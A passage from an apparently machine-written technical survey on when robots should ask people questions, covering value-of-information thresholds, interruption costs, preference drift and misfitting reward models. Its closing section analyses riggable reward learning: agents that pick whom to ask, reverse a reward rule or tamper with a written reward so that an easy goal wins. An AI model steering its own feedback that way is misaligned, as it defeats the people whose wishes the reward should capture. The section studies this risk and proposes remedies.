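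A car whose belief is outside the range can still be wrong about its passenger. Suppose 80% of passengers are hurried and the designer uses that figure as the starting belief. The EVOI is then 0.04, so the car overtakes without asking, and a cautious passenger loses 0.5 at every lorry. Since EVOI excludes the benefit of an answer at later lorries, a designer who expects ten similar decisions could compensate by dividing c by ten. With c = 0.005, the car asks at any belief between 0.13 and 0.87.

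### Setting the threshold

The threshold is in the same units as the reward, so a value that works for one robot may be useless for another. If a designer doubles all the car's rewards and halves β to match, every EVOI doubles. With the threshold still at 0.05, the car could then ask at beliefs between 0.17 and 0.83.

Myers and colleagues choose the threshold c by trial, using simulation or data stored during training to find a value that produces roughly the number of questions they want. They used 0.05 for driving and 0.03 for pushing objects. In the grid worlds, c had to fall below about 0.0012 before the agent's average score passed 0.5, with five to ten questions per run. This is likely because mistakes there reduce the reward only slightly. With a discount of 0.99 per step, a two-step detour lowers the reward at the goal by only about 2%, so one answer cannot improve the next move by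 much. Similar values of c produced similar behaviour in all three grid layouts, which suggests that a threshold can carry over between tasks with the same kind of reward.

The researchers also ran the driving simulation with five thresholds from 0.002 to 1.25 and the pushing simulation with five from 0.0075 to 0.12, and plotted the average score against the number of questions. A designer can use such a curve to decide how many interruptions a better score is worth. But the curve depends on the simulated traffic. If difficult choices are more common on real roads, passengers will get more questions than the designer intended.

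The designer can also set c to the amount of reward a person would give up to avoid a question. If a passenger would accept a one-minute delay to avoid a question, and the reward function deducts 0.05 for a minute's delay, c should be 0.05. This gives the threshold a meaning outside the simulation, but it only works if the designer can translate rewards into something people recognise.

One of the rivals to EVOI in the 2023 experiments had the agent ask whenever it was uncertain, meaning that the Q-value of the best action varied widely across the possible tasks. In the grid worlds, this method did worse than asking at random. Myers and colleagues suggest that its questions had little to do with the important decisions. They also point out that a fixed rule can leave the agent in a state where it needs to ask but never will, whereas an agent that asks at random eventually gets out. A robot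 using EVOI could get stuck in the same way if c is too high.

### Making repeated interruptions more expensive

A constant threshold treats the third question in a minute like the first question of the day. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, use an interruption cost that is high just after a question and then falls:

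C(t) = C_max − (C_max − C_min) × t/T while t is less than T, and C_min afterwards

Here t is the time since the last question and T is the time the cost takes to reach its minimum. Their robot helps a person cook without knowing which dish the person has in mind, so the uncertainty is about an unclear goal. It asks when

uncertainty about the goal > C(t) × log(number of plausible goals)

The logarithm is the maximum uncertainty possible with that number of goals, so C(t) is the fraction of that maximum that the robot must reach before it may ask.

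Suppose the car used this rule, with a cost that falls from 0.9 to 0.3 over 60 seconds. After one answer its belief is 0.88, which leaves 0.53 bits of uncertainty out of a maximum of 1. The cost drops below 0.53 after about 37 seconds, and the car asks again, even though repeating the question has an EVOI of zero. The rule also makes the robot commit to asking before it checks whether any question would help.

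A designer could avoid both problems by keeping EVOI and lowering c over time, for example from 0.15 just after a question to 0.05 a minute later. Ghose and colleagues report fewer mistakes and more stable predictions in cooking tasks than with rival methods. However, their robot also learns from the person's actions, so comparing it with a method that uses only language or only actions cannot isolate the effect of lowering c.

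### Comparing the costs of acting and asking

Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, put explicit prices on both choices. They study failures, such as an object slipping from a simulated robot's gripper. The robot can carry out the repair that fits its own diagnosis, or ask a person one question first. A correct repair costs 1 unit, a wrong one adds 10 for undoing the damage, and a question costs 3. If the diagnosis is correct with probability p, then

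expected cost of acting = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 11 = 11 − 10p

The person is a script that names the right cause 80% of the time, gives an unhelpful reply 15% of the time, and names a wrong cause 5% of the time. After an unhelpful reply, the robot falls back on its own diagnosis:

expected cost of asking = 3 + 0.80 × 1 + 0.15 × (11 − 10p) + 0.05 × 11 = 6 − 1.5p

| Robot's diagnostic accuracy | Expected cost of acting | Expected cost of asking | Better choice |
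|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 7.0 | 5.4 | Ask |
| 80% | 3.0 | 4.8 | Act |

The two penalties are equal at an accuracy of about 59%. If the penalty for a question is 1, the robot should ask at any accuracy below 82%. If the penalty is 6, it should ask only below 24%, and if it is 10, it should never ask.

This is the threshold rule in different units. When the robot's diagnoses are 40% accurate, an answer saves an average of 4.6 units, which exceeds the 3-unit penalty for asking. At 80% accuracy, it saves only 1.2. Unlike a robot that uses Bayes' rule, this one always follows an answer that names a cause. Even if its diagnoses were perfect, asking would lose 0.5 units before the penalty, because the robot would follow the person's mistaken answers.

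The same calculation could use the probability that an action suits the passenger in place of diagnostic accuracy. In either case, the robot needs a realistic estimate of how often it is right. Pathak and Krishna let six open vision-language models of 7 to 16 billion parameters choose when to ask, and none adjusted how often it asked in response to the stated penalty for asking. One asked every time. Another asked in only 19–29% of cases, even when the penalty was low and its diagnoses were usually wrong. The models' stated confidence did not help, since one reported 50 out of 100 for every grasp failure and another reported 100 even when it had just answered that the cause could not be determined. Pathak and Krishna conclude that a robot should base the decision on measured accuracy and stated penalties. They did not test the most capable models, which may do better.

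They also found that an answer can help less than its accuracy suggests. When the scripted person implied the cause in everyday language instead of naming it, one model's accuracy after asking fell from 79% to 54%. A preference question with two fixed options largely avoids this problem.

After a failed grasp, a robot can also check its own sensors. Reading the force data, at a penalty of 0.5, was the best choice for four of the six models once the penalty for asking a question reached 6. A force sensor cannot detect whether a passenger is in a hurry, but a car could check a record of her earlier choices before interrupting her.

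### A daily limit on questions

*PACT*, by He, Li and colleagues (2026), gives a household robot a fixed number of questions per day. The robot takes into account how many it has left when deciding whether to ask, and when it has none left, it has to act on the information it already has. It asks what the person intends to do and what help they need, so its questions mostly concern unclear goals.

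A limit on questions makes them worth saving. Suppose the car has one question left and is likely to meet two lorries. Asking at the first has an EVOI of 0.10. At the second, the EVOI is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.19, an average of 0.12, so the car should wait. But if it reaches the last decision of the day with a question unused, the limit gives it no reason not to ask, however small the benefit. Adding a minimum EVOI would prevent such low-value questions.

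In the main version of PACT, the robot learns when to ask from these rewards, where k is the cost of a question:

| | Robot asks | Robot acts without asking |
|---|---|---|
| It needed to ask | 1 − k | −1 |
| It did not need to ask | −k | 1 |

If the robot needs to ask with probability r, the average reward is r − k for asking and 1 − 2r for acting. To maximize its reward on that step alone, the robot should ask when r is above (1 + k)/3, which is 0.4 if k is 0.2. Another version learns from penalties for interrupting and for making a mistake. It asks when its estimated probability of needing help exceeds the interruption penalty divided by the mistake penalty. If the mistake penalty is five times the interruption penalty, this threshold is 20%.

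He and colleagues tested PACT with ten simulated people in simulated homes, with 12 hourly decisions a day for several days. Robots that could ask questions generally worked out the person's intentions and needs better than robots that could not. The two versions described above often asked many questions at first and fewer as they learned about the person. But the simulated people always answered truthfully, which made questions more valuable than they would be with real users.

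To compare methods, the researchers divide accuracy by one plus the average number of questions per step. This measure penalizes questions heavily, because a question raises the score only if the number of correct steps it adds exceeds the current score. At a score of 0.6, a question that raises the chance of helping correctly from 50% to 100% adds 0.5 correct steps on average, so it lowers the score unless the answer also helps later.

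### Learning from past interventions

A robot can also learn from experience when a person's help is useful. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) study robots that get stuck or explore inefficiently, so the robots are again asking for help with failures. They trained a policy on 134 simulated runs, using data from the earlier study of 27 operators in tunnels and a model of how novices and experts intervene. The policy learns to predict how much progress the robot would make alone and after help.

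During training, each step that adds to the explored area earns 1 point and each step that does not loses 1. If a request leads to useful help, it earns

1 + 10 / (1 + exp(−increase in explored area))

Any increase therefore earns more than 6 points. The policy loses 1 point when help produces no progress, or when nobody answers a request and the robot then manages alone. The reward includes no separate penalty for taking the operator's attention, so it teaches the policy to avoid useless requests but does little to discourage useful ones that come at a bad moment.

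Jiang and colleagues then had 20 people supervise a four-legged Spot robot outdoors in three ten-minute sessions while checking labels on objects the robot had detected. One session had no alerts. In another, a fixed rule sent an alert if the robot moved less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds or explored nothing new for 10 seconds.

| Average per session | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned policy |
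|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by useful help | – | 47% | 63% |
| Area explored, in square metres | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Reported workload | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

Participants reported the highest workload in the session without alerts. Several said that alerts spared them from watching the robot constantly, which suggests that an interruption can save attention as well as use it. A designer who counts only the attention each question takes may therefore set c too high. Trust in the robot did not differ significantly between the sessions, nor did perceived usefulness between the two kinds of alert.

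Such a policy would be harder to train for preference questions. The robot can measure the area it has explored after each intervention, but a car cannot directly measure its passenger's satisfaction. It would need a substitute, such as whether the passenger later overrides its choice.

### When the answer arrives late

Myers and colleagues' method does not account for the time an expert takes to answer. In the Spot study, an average of 11 seconds passed between an alert from the learned policy and the robot's return to useful exploration. Answering a preference question should take less time, because the 11 seconds include the robot's recovery and choosing between two options should be quicker than guiding a robot around an obstacle. But even a shorter delay could matter in driving, since a car at 110 km/h covers about 340 metres in 11 seconds.

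Myers and colleagues suggest asking the expert several steps before the robot faces a decision. The robot would learn a model of how its surroundings change and use that model to predict which decisions are coming and what the EVOI will be. The expert would have longer to answer, but the predicted decision may never arise.

Suppose the car sees the lorry 15 seconds before it would have to decide whether to overtake or slow down. The lorry may turn off, so the chance that the car will have to choose is 60%. The chance that the passenger will answer in time is 80%. For this lorry, the question is worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.19, or about 0.09. If the car waits until 5 seconds before the decision, the chance that it will have to choose rises to 95%, but the chance of an answer in time may be only 30%. The question is then worth about 0.05. The car can still learn something about its passenger from a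 late answer and use it for the next lorry.

When an answer is delayed, the car should update its belief using the Q-values for the situation it asked about, but the passenger may be responding to the road as it looks when she answers. If a motorcycle has pulled alongside since the question and she answers "slow down" because of it, the car will wrongly infer that she prefers cautious driving. It can reduce this risk by withdrawing a question when the situation changes.

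While the robot waits for an answer, it needs a default action that is safe and leaves both options open. Easing off behind the lorry still allows the car to overtake later, whereas pulling out commits it. Stopping is a suitable default for an arm moving a cup, but not for a car on a motorway. Waiting also reduces the average reward. If the loss is 0.01 per second, the net value of a question with an EVOI of 0.19 falls to the threshold of 0.05 after 14 seconds. If the car expects to wait longer than that, it should not ask. If it has asked and no answer comes in time, it can act on its existing belief, without treating silence as evidence for either option.

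These remedies remain largely untested. Jiang and colleagues also assumed immediate replies in their simulations, though they acknowledge that real users may respond late or ignore a request.

### What people say about the timing

In Myers and colleagues' user study, 22 people answered questions from a simulated car and rated each method on a seven-point scale. EVOI averaged 5.3 for asking at the important decision points, compared with 4.0 for the uncertainty-based method and 4.2 for asking at random. Both differences were statistically significant. EVOI also averaged higher than the uncertainty-based method on whether the questions were "intelligently timed and picked", 4.9 to 4.3, but that difference could be due to chance.

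*EgoAsk* (Hu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared asking questions during a task with asking them afterwards. Eighteen people wore smart glasses while tidying five objects per round, and taught a household robot who owned each object, how they used it and where it belonged. Some of this information was about preferences and some was factual. To decide whether to ask during the task, the system scored each missing piece of information from 0 to 2 on both its relevance to the current activity and its usefulness in later tasks. It multiplied the two scores and asked about the piece of information with the highest product, or waited if every product was zero.

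Eleven participants most preferred being asked questions during the task, five preferred questions afterwards, and two preferred to volunteer information themselves. Participants reported needing to recall what they had been doing more when questions came afterwards, at 5.3 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6. They rated questions during the task as more interrupting, at 3.2 compared with 2.3, but this evidence is weak because the overall test across the three conditions was not significant. Overall workload was about the same in all three. The participants were aged 19 to 33 and tidied at their own pace in a laboratory, so they may have minded interruptions less than someone in a hurry at home.

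In the interviews, participants described problems that don't show up in the averages. One had moved on to other objects while the system was still asking about the first. Another wanted to pause the questions when busy, and a third preferred to answer later in a comfortable place. But one participant would rather be interrupted a few times than worry afterwards about what the robot had missed. Hu and colleagues' robot needed the answers only for future tasks, so it could wait for them. A car could likewise wait until the next stop to ask about the passenger's usual following distance, but an answer about how to handle the lorry ahead cannot improve that decision once the car has passed it.

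## When preferences or surroundings change during operation

A passenger who is late for a meeting in the morning may be in no hurry on the way home. A car that keeps her morning answers will still use them that evening to decide what to do behind lorries. Researchers call such a change drift, whether in the person's preferences or in the surroundings. The belief update described so far does not allow for drift, because Myers and colleagues assume that a single value of ω explains every answer. That assumption suits their experiments, where the belief covers one run with a fixed task, but it suits a robot that keeps its belief for weeks much less well.

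### Why old answers outweigh new ones

Suppose the car asks its passenger six questions about overtaking before they set off, and she picks overtaking every time. With the usual Q-values and β = 4, each answer multiplies the odds of "hurried" by 7.4, so six answers raise them to about 163,000 to 1. If a cautious passenger then takes her place and picks slowing down six times, the car's belief in "hurried" only returns to one half. The car would need a seventh such answer before it slowed down, because the formula gives old and recent answers the same weight.

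The car will never ask its new passenger those seven questions, because no single answer could change its action and so each question has an EVOI of zero. It overtakes every lorry, and he loses 0.5 each time.

A learner that keeps asking questions can still recover slowly after preferences change. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) simulated people who answered up to 50 comparisons and changed their preferences once partway through. Before the change, active learning always predicted their choices better than random questions did. When the choices had five features, an active method based on information gain regained its lead within about 20 comparisons, even after a complete change of preferences. With ten features and a late change, it often did no better than random questions for the rest of the test, and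 sometimes did worse. Both learners kept the outdated answers, but the active one also used them to choose its next questions.

Real people's preferences can be this unstable. Keswani and colleagues cite a study in which people chose which of two patients should receive a kidney, 60 times a day for ten days. The importance many of them gave to each feature of the patients varied significantly from day to day. Choices about lorries are easier than moral dilemmas, so they may be more stable.

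### Allowing for a change at every decision

One remedy is to assume a small chance, s, that the passenger's type has switched since the last decision:

belief now = (1 − s) × old belief + s × (1 − old belief)

This is the prediction step of a hidden Markov model, a standard tool for tracking something that changes unobserved. With s = 2%, each decision moves the belief 4% of the remaining distance toward one half, so a belief of 0.88 falls to 0.87 and then 0.85. If the asking threshold c is 0.05, the car asks again when the belief drops below 0.78, which happens at the eighth decision after the answer.

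If the passenger picks overtaking again, the belief rises to 0.96 and the car waits 13 decisions before its next question. If she picks slowing down, the belief falls to 0.32, which is still within the range where the car asks, so it asks again before acting. The assumption also limits how much old answers count. If the car received an answer at every lorry, two contrary answers would bring the belief below one half, even after six or more consistent ones.

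The price is more questions when nothing has changed. The table assumes a passenger who stays the same for 100 decisions and answers consistently.

| Assumed chance of a switch per decision | Decisions until the second question | Decisions between later questions | Total questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never asks again | – | 1 |
| 0.5% | 31 | 50 | 3 |
| 2% | 8 | 13 | 9 |
| 10% | 2 | 3 | 34 |

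At an assumed 2%, the car asks this passenger eight unnecessary questions. If each counts as a loss of 0.05, the same as the asking threshold, the total loss is 0.4, which is less than the loss from a single wrong decision. If a passenger's preference does change just after an answer, the car may make the wrong decision at 12 lorries before it asks again, for a total loss of 6. Without the assumption, it would make the wrong decision at every lorry from then on. The extra questions are worthwhile here, but at an assumed 10% the car asks 33 of them, which most passengers would probably find annoying.

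A constant switch probability s does not use information that the car often has. A switch is much more likely when one passenger replaces another than between one lorry and the next on the same road. The car could return to its starting belief whenever the passenger changes, and use a very small s in between.

People can also announce a change. A passenger who mentions that her meeting has been cancelled tells the car more than several answers about lorries would. *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) describes a robot that can use such statements directly. It stores reasons for and against each option, gives each reason a numerical strength, and picks the option with the strongest overall support. Adding a reason or changing the strength of an old one can alter the decision immediately, without retraining.

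### Forgetting only what is out of date

Most changes affect only some of a person's preferences. A passenger who is no longer late may be happy to go slower but want the same following distance. If the car assumes that a change replaces all of ω, it will gradually lose what it learned about following distance and have to ask again.

Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026), in *PEARL*, propose selective forgetting for a system that chooses between responses from several language models rather than controlling a robot. The system predicts how highly a particular user will rate each response, chooses one, and then receives the user's rating of it. In ordinary systems of this type, confidence about a feature of the responses only increases, so after a user's tastes change, the system stays confident in a wrong prediction and stops exploring alternatives.

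PEARL keeps a running average of its prediction errors for each user:

new average = 0.3 × old average + 0.7 × latest error

If the latest error exceeds the old average, PEARL increases its uncertainty about the combination of features that produced the bad prediction. The increase is proportional to the square of the error, and a cap keeps the uncertainty from exceeding its level before PEARL saw any data. Uncertainty about unrelated features does not change. The average also controls how strongly PEARL's exploration favors responses it is uncertain about. If a user's errors jump from 0.1 to 0.5, a single rating raises the average to 0.38 and makes this effect nearly four times as strong.

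Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy introduced moderate drift in a test with 1,500 users and 21 language models. PEARL scored 4.0 points higher than a system that always picked the response with the best prediction. It also scored 3 to 10 points higher than methods that forget everything at the same rate, either by discarding all data older than a certain age or by steadily reducing its weight. When preferences were stable, PEARL did about as well as always picking the best prediction, so forgetting did little harm.

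This drift was artificial, and real changes may be less tidy. PEARL also receives a rating after every choice, whereas a car that asks one question every 13 decisions would have far fewer chances to detect an error. The principle should still apply to robots. A designer could give each part of ω its own probability of switching, and raise that probability when answers about that part become hard to predict.

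### Finding out from a mistake

A robot can also learn about a change when somebody corrects it. In *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026) built an agent that stores a user's preferences in a written memory. If the memory does not cover a request, the agent asks a question before acting. If the user corrects it afterwards, it updates the memory. When a user who used to like Coke but now prefers Sprite asks for her favourite drink, the agent finds Coke in its memory and brings it without asking. The researchers describe such an agent as "confidently wrong", because it is not uncertain enough to ask.

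Liang and colleagues prove that if an agent's memory never leaves it in doubt and it ignores feedback after acting, its expected number of mistakes after a change can grow in proportion to the number of tasks. An agent that corrects its memory after the first mistake makes at most about one mistake per change. They also give a limit for an agent that uses both kinds of feedback. Apart from a constant factor, its expected number of mistakes is at most

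K + γT / mᵏ

where K is the number of changes, T is the number of tasks, γ is the fraction of tasks where the agent is in doubt, and k is the number of questions it asks about each of those, with m possible answers per question. With 1,000 tasks, three changes, doubt about one task in ten and two yes-or-no questions each time, this comes to 3 + 25 = 28. In the researchers' tests on household-robot and shopping tasks, agents with a memory and both kinds of feedback consistently did better than agents that lacked one of these.

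The proof applies to an agent that asks only when in doubt and whose doubt does not grow with time, so it does not show that questions before acting are useless for detecting change. The car that assumes a 2% chance of a switch becomes less certain with every decision, so it eventually asks even if the last answer it received was clear.

In a car, a complaint might be a remark that the last manoeuvre was too fast, or a foot on the brake. The car could treat either as an answer in favour of slowing down and update its belief in the usual way. The car doesn't need to ask any questions, but the passenger has to sit through at least one unwelcome manoeuvre after each change, which would be unacceptable for the passenger with an injured neck. This approach also relies on passengers complaining, and many would put up with an uncomfortable ride in silence.

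Gradual changes are harder to follow, since the robot's estimate is always somewhat out of date. *PREFER* (2026), which writes personalised summaries of product reviews, was tested with a simulated user whose interest moved slowly from one topic to another. Its estimates lagged because feedback arrived only after each summary. A version that chose its material partly at random recovered better than one with a different selection rule, which suggests that some variety helps a system avoid getting stuck on its early choices. Similarly, a car could occasionally slow down behind a lorry when the road is quiet, so that its passenger can say if she prefers it.

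### Moods that come and go

A person who is sometimes calm and sometimes impatient may have two lasting sets of preferences. If the car discards one set when her mood changes, it has to relearn that set when the mood returns. Bıyık's 2022 thesis includes a method, first published with Basu and others in 2019, that learns a separate reward function for each mood, or preference mode, and learns what makes the person switch between them.

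This method links its questions together because an ordinary comparison of two short clips cannot show a switch in preferences. The person first watches a clip that sets the scene, such as another car cutting in. She chooses between two continuations of that clip, then between two continuations of the one she chose. If speed matters more to her in the second choice than in the first, the method can attribute the difference to what happened in between, whereas an ordinary method would treat it as a mistake.

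With two modes, and no prior reason to expect either, the probability that the person is impatient during the next clip is

P(impatient next) = exp(u₁) / (exp(u₁) + exp(u₂))

where u₁ and u₂ measure how strongly the clip she has just watched pushes her towards impatience and towards calm. If u₁ is 1.5 and u₂ is 0.5, the probability is 0.73. The method learns how u₁ and u₂ depend on events such as being cut up by another driver.

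The car could use this to decide when to check its belief. Suppose it is 95% sure that its passenger is cautious. On a quiet road with a 2% chance of a switch, it would wait 12 decisions before asking. Now suppose another driver cuts in, and the model puts the chance that this makes a cautious passenger hurried at 30%. The car's confidence that the passenger is cautious drops to about 67%, and it asks at the next lorry.

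In simulations, the method recovered the reward functions for both modes, even when the simulated people made mistakes. It learned faster about the mode a person was in more often, and needed more questions to learn what caused the switches. In a study with ten real people, the average reward under the two modes that the method learned differed by only 6% to 12% for each person. Participants liked drives that suited the learned reward functions better than drives based on altered or random ones, but their ratings did not depend significantly on which mode the situation should have put them in. Bıyık calls the study inconclusive on whether people switch modes, and suggests that the simulator may not have been realistic enough to make anybody angry.

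### People who are still learning what they want

Some preferences change because people are finding out what they like. A passenger riding in a self-driving car for the first time does not yet know how it feels when the car overtakes. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) study a simple version of this. A person repeatedly asks a robot for one of several options. The robot decides which option to carry out, but only the person experiences how good it is.

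If the person already knows what she likes and makes only random mistakes, the robot can carry out her most frequent request, and its total expected loss stays finite. The same policy can fail permanently with a person who is still learning. Suppose the car's first overtaking manoeuvre happens to be unpleasant, so the passenger asks it to slow down from then on. Slowing down becomes her most frequent request, and the car does it every time. She never experiences a better overtaking manoeuvre, so she has no reason to change her request. Chan and colleagues prove that this can happen with a person who always asks for what has worked best so far.

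In their simulations, a robot that took the person's learning into account did better by trying options for her, then observing what she asked for, and then settling on the best one. They also prove that if a person asks most often for the option with the best results so far, a robot can make poor choices vanishingly rare in the long run by repeating every option from time to time, at longer and longer intervals. For the car, this would mean overtaking now and then with a passenger who has asked it not to. She may resent this, and it could change what she wants.

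A person who learns well alone is not necessarily easier for a robot to help. Someone who repeats a choice after a good result and changes it after a bad one will never settle on the best option without help. But the robot can infer from each of this person's requests exactly how the last choice turned out. If every result is either good or bad, the robot can do as well as the best possible learner who experiences the results directly.

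*Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) extends this to people who are also learning how their actions affect the world. Its experiments used simulated demonstrators in a small grid with 25 possible reward functions. Even after 181 demonstrations, a robot that wrongly assumed the demonstrator's behaviour was fixed gave the true reward function a probability barely above the 4% of a blind guess. A robot that allowed for learning usually did much better, even if it had the details of the learning process wrong.

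The inferences were worst for the earliest demonstrations, which supports the usual approach of letting people practise first. Giles and Chan expect something similar when people compare demonstrations, because participants may misunderstand the instructions at first. To allow for this, a car could use a low β, such as 1, for a new passenger's first few answers and raise it to 4 later.

A robot can sometimes learn more about a person's preferences while she is still learning how her options work than after she knows. For example, if two buttons each deliver an apple or a banana at random, a person who knows this has no reason to prefer either button, so the robot cannot infer her taste in fruit from her choice. A person who does not know this will tend to press the same button again after getting a fruit she likes and try the other after getting one she dislikes. A robot that watches both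 presses can work out which fruit she prefers.

### When the surroundings change

Changed surroundings can mislead any robot whose library contains only tasks that differ in reward alone, as the icy road misled the car earlier.

Suppose a robot pushes boxes across a warehouse floor to either a near mark or a far one. It initially assigns each mark a probability of 0.50 and asks whether to push firmly or gently. It learned its Q-values on a dry floor.

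| Goal | Q-value of a firm push | Q-value of a gentle push |
|---|---|---|
| Far mark | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Near mark | 0.3 | 0.8 |

The expert wants the box at the far mark, but the floor is now wet. She chooses a gentle push, which will slide the box to that mark, over a firm one, which will send it into the wall. The robot still assumes the floor is dry. With β = 4, it assigns her answer a probability of 0.17 if the goal is the far mark and 0.88 if it is the near one. Its belief in the far mark falls from 0.50 to 0.16, and after three such answers it is below 0.01. The robot now aims for the near mark, even though all three answers were correct. If it had accounted for the wet floor, where a gentle push is better for either mark, its belief would have stayed close to 0.50.

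The robot can detect the water by watching the box. If it expects a push to move the box 20 centimetres and the box slides 50, the floor must be different, because preferences do not affect friction. To use this evidence, the robot needs a model of how boxes move, which the stored Q-values do not provide. It could then keep a belief over combinations of goal and floor, and update it from both the box's movement and the expert's answers. It would also need Q-values for every combination, so a library of 100 tasks and five kinds of floor would need 500 sets.

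The robot can also ask about outcomes instead of actions, which is safer when its surroundings may have changed. For example, if it shows the expert a picture of the box at each mark and asks which is better, her answer does not depend on the floor.

*Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* treats a change of user as separate from the other shifts a humanoid robot faces after deployment. The distinction matters because each kind of shift needs a different response.

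| Sign | The person's preferences have changed | The surroundings have changed | The library lacks the person's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects move as the robot predicts | Yes | No | Yes |
| Pattern of answers | They fit one task, then another | They shift when the movement does | They fit no task well from the start |
| Other people in the same place | Answer as before | Also change their answers | Answer as before |
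| Suitable response | Forget old answers and ask again | Correct the model of movement and the Q-values | Add a feature or retrain |

None of these signs is conclusive by itself. Rain may change both the tyres' grip and how fast a nervous passenger wants to go, and the car would then have to correct its Q-values and its belief about her preferences.

### When no reward in the library fits

The carsick passenger described earlier picked overtaking six times out of ten. The car then assigned almost all of its probability to the hurried type, because it had no way to test whether either type fitted her.

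A designer can add that test by including a third possibility, "none of these", under which every answer has a probability of one half. Suppose "none of these" starts with a probability of 5% and the other two types share the rest equally. Its probability rises to about 52% after the passenger's ten answers, and to 99% after thirty answers in the same proportion. The test rarely gives false alarms. If a hurried passenger picks overtaking nine times out of ten, the probability of "none of these" falls below 1%.

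A passenger who answers at random would produce the same result. To tell the two apart, the car can repeat a question about the same stretch of road. A passenger who is guessing will often change her answer, while the carsick passenger will usually repeat hers. The car could also check whether the passenger's answers vary with something its sensors record but its reward function leaves out, such as how sharply it would have to swerve. If they do, the designer has found the missing feature.

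Another warning sign, suggested by Keswani and colleagues' simulations, is that questions chosen by active learning improve the robot's predictions no more than random ones do. The reward model may then be of the wrong kind. The learners they tested assumed a weighted sum of features, while the simulated people used if-then rules, combined features in other ways, or considered features that the learner could not see. The more features the learner was missing, the less accurate it became and the smaller the advantage of active learning over random questions. A designer could check for this sign by setting aside some of a person's answers and comparing how well the robot predicts them after each type of question.

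All of these checks need more answers than a robot using EVOI would normally collect. With a threshold of 0.05, the car stops asking after the carsick passenger's first answer, long before it could detect a poor fit. Even if it asked every 13 decisions, it would have to meet more than 100 lorries to collect ten answers. It would do better to ask a batch of test questions while parked and to count complaints during the ride as evidence too. The designer also has to decide what the car does once "none of these" becomes likely, since that possibility has no Q-values. A reasonable choice is to stay behind the lorry and ask the passenger an open question about what she dislikes about the ride.

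## When the robot's behaviour shapes the feedback

A robot that learns during a run decides whom to ask, when to ask, and what it is doing when it asks. Each of these can affect the answer, and the answer affects which reward the robot pursues next. The robot could therefore end up pursuing a reward that is easy to earn but that nobody wanted. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses this risk for any agent that learns its reward function while pursuing it.

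### The child who chooses which parent to ask

In their example, a child is unsure whether to become a banker or a doctor. She asks one parent and adopts the answer as her reward function. Banking is the easier career to do well in, so she will get a reward of 10 if she adopts the banker's reward function and only 1 if she adopts the doctor's.

If the child knows that her mother would say "banker" and her father "doctor", she can choose her career by choosing which parent to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process riggable, because the learner's actions change the reward function she can expect to learn. In an unriggable process, the expected reward function is the same whatever the learner does.

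A stricter property is that answers only reveal a fact that the world has already fixed. The researchers call such a process uninfluenceable:

P(reward function | history) = Σ P(reward function | world) × P(world | history), summed over all possible worlds

The history, which includes the learner's own actions, appears only in the last term. So her actions can help her find out which world she is in, but they can't change that world's reward function. If the parents always agree but the child doesn't know what they agree on, her learning is uninfluenceable, because she would learn the same thing from either parent.

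Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes are influenceable. If each parent is equally likely to say either career, independently of the other, the child has an even chance of becoming a banker whichever parent she asks, so her learning is unriggable. It is still influenceable, because when the parents disagree, her choice of parent decides the career.

Even an unriggable process can go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides which side an agent plays at chess, and the agent earns a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the rule so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. Either way, there is a one-half chance that it will be rewarded for a win by white, so the process is unriggable. The agent reverses the rule anyway, because losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning.

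Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. If a process is unriggable and the set of possible worlds is large enough, they can construct an uninfluenceable process that leads to the same best behaviour. But the reward functions in this construction can be strange. In the example of the two independent parents, a world where both say "banker" gets one and a half times the banker's reward function minus half the doctor's. The theorem is therefore little reassurance about a process that is only unriggable.

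A riggable process can also make an agent accept a loss that no goal would justify. Suppose the child loses 1 point for asking her mother, whatever the career. She still asks her mother, because she would get 9 points that way and only 1 by asking her father, even though asking him would score higher on both reward functions. The researchers prove that an agent with an unriggable process never gives up reward in this way.

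### Two residents and one robot

A household robot can have the same problem. Ruth and Sam live together, and their robot clears up after dinner. Sam is happy if it stacks the plates by the sink. Ruth wants them washed and put away, which the robot does badly.

| Whose wishes | Q-value of stacking | Q-value of washing |
|---|---|---|
| Sam's | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Ruth's | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Equal weight to both | 0.5 | 0.35 |

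Suppose the designer has programmed the robot to serve whichever resident it asks, and to give both equal weight if it asks neither. The robot already knows what each would say. Without asking, the highest value it can achieve is 0.5. Asking Sam raises this to 0.9 and asking Ruth lowers it to 0.4, so the usual calculation gives an EVOI of 0.4 for Sam and −0.1 for Ruth. The robot therefore asks Sam every evening. If only Ruth is home, it asks nobody and stacks the plates.

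A designer can use these numbers as a simple test. A question whose answer the robot already knows should have an EVOI of zero, and no question should have a negative EVOI. If either condition fails, the robot is counting a change of goal as a gain.

The designer can remove the problem by deciding beforehand whose wishes count, for example those of whoever cooked. If Ruth cooked, Sam's answer matters only as evidence of what Ruth wants.

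### The counterfactual remedy

Armstrong and colleagues offer a general remedy in which the designer chooses a default policy and the agent pursues the reward function it would have learned by following that policy, whatever it actually does. For example, an agent told to maximise whatever reward someone will write down and put in an envelope an hour from now can write its own. If it is told instead to maximise the reward that person would have written had the agent never been switched on, it gains nothing by tampering with the envelope.

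They tested this in a small grid. The father stands one square to the agent's west and the mother two squares to its east, with money to the north and a stethoscope to the south. The money is worth 10 to a banker, the stethoscope is worth 1 to a doctor, and each move costs 0.1. An ordinary agent that has asked neither parent gives both careers equal weight. The counterfactual agent's default is to visit the mother, so its reward function is always the one she would name. The table gives the rewards that the best learned policies earn under that reward function.

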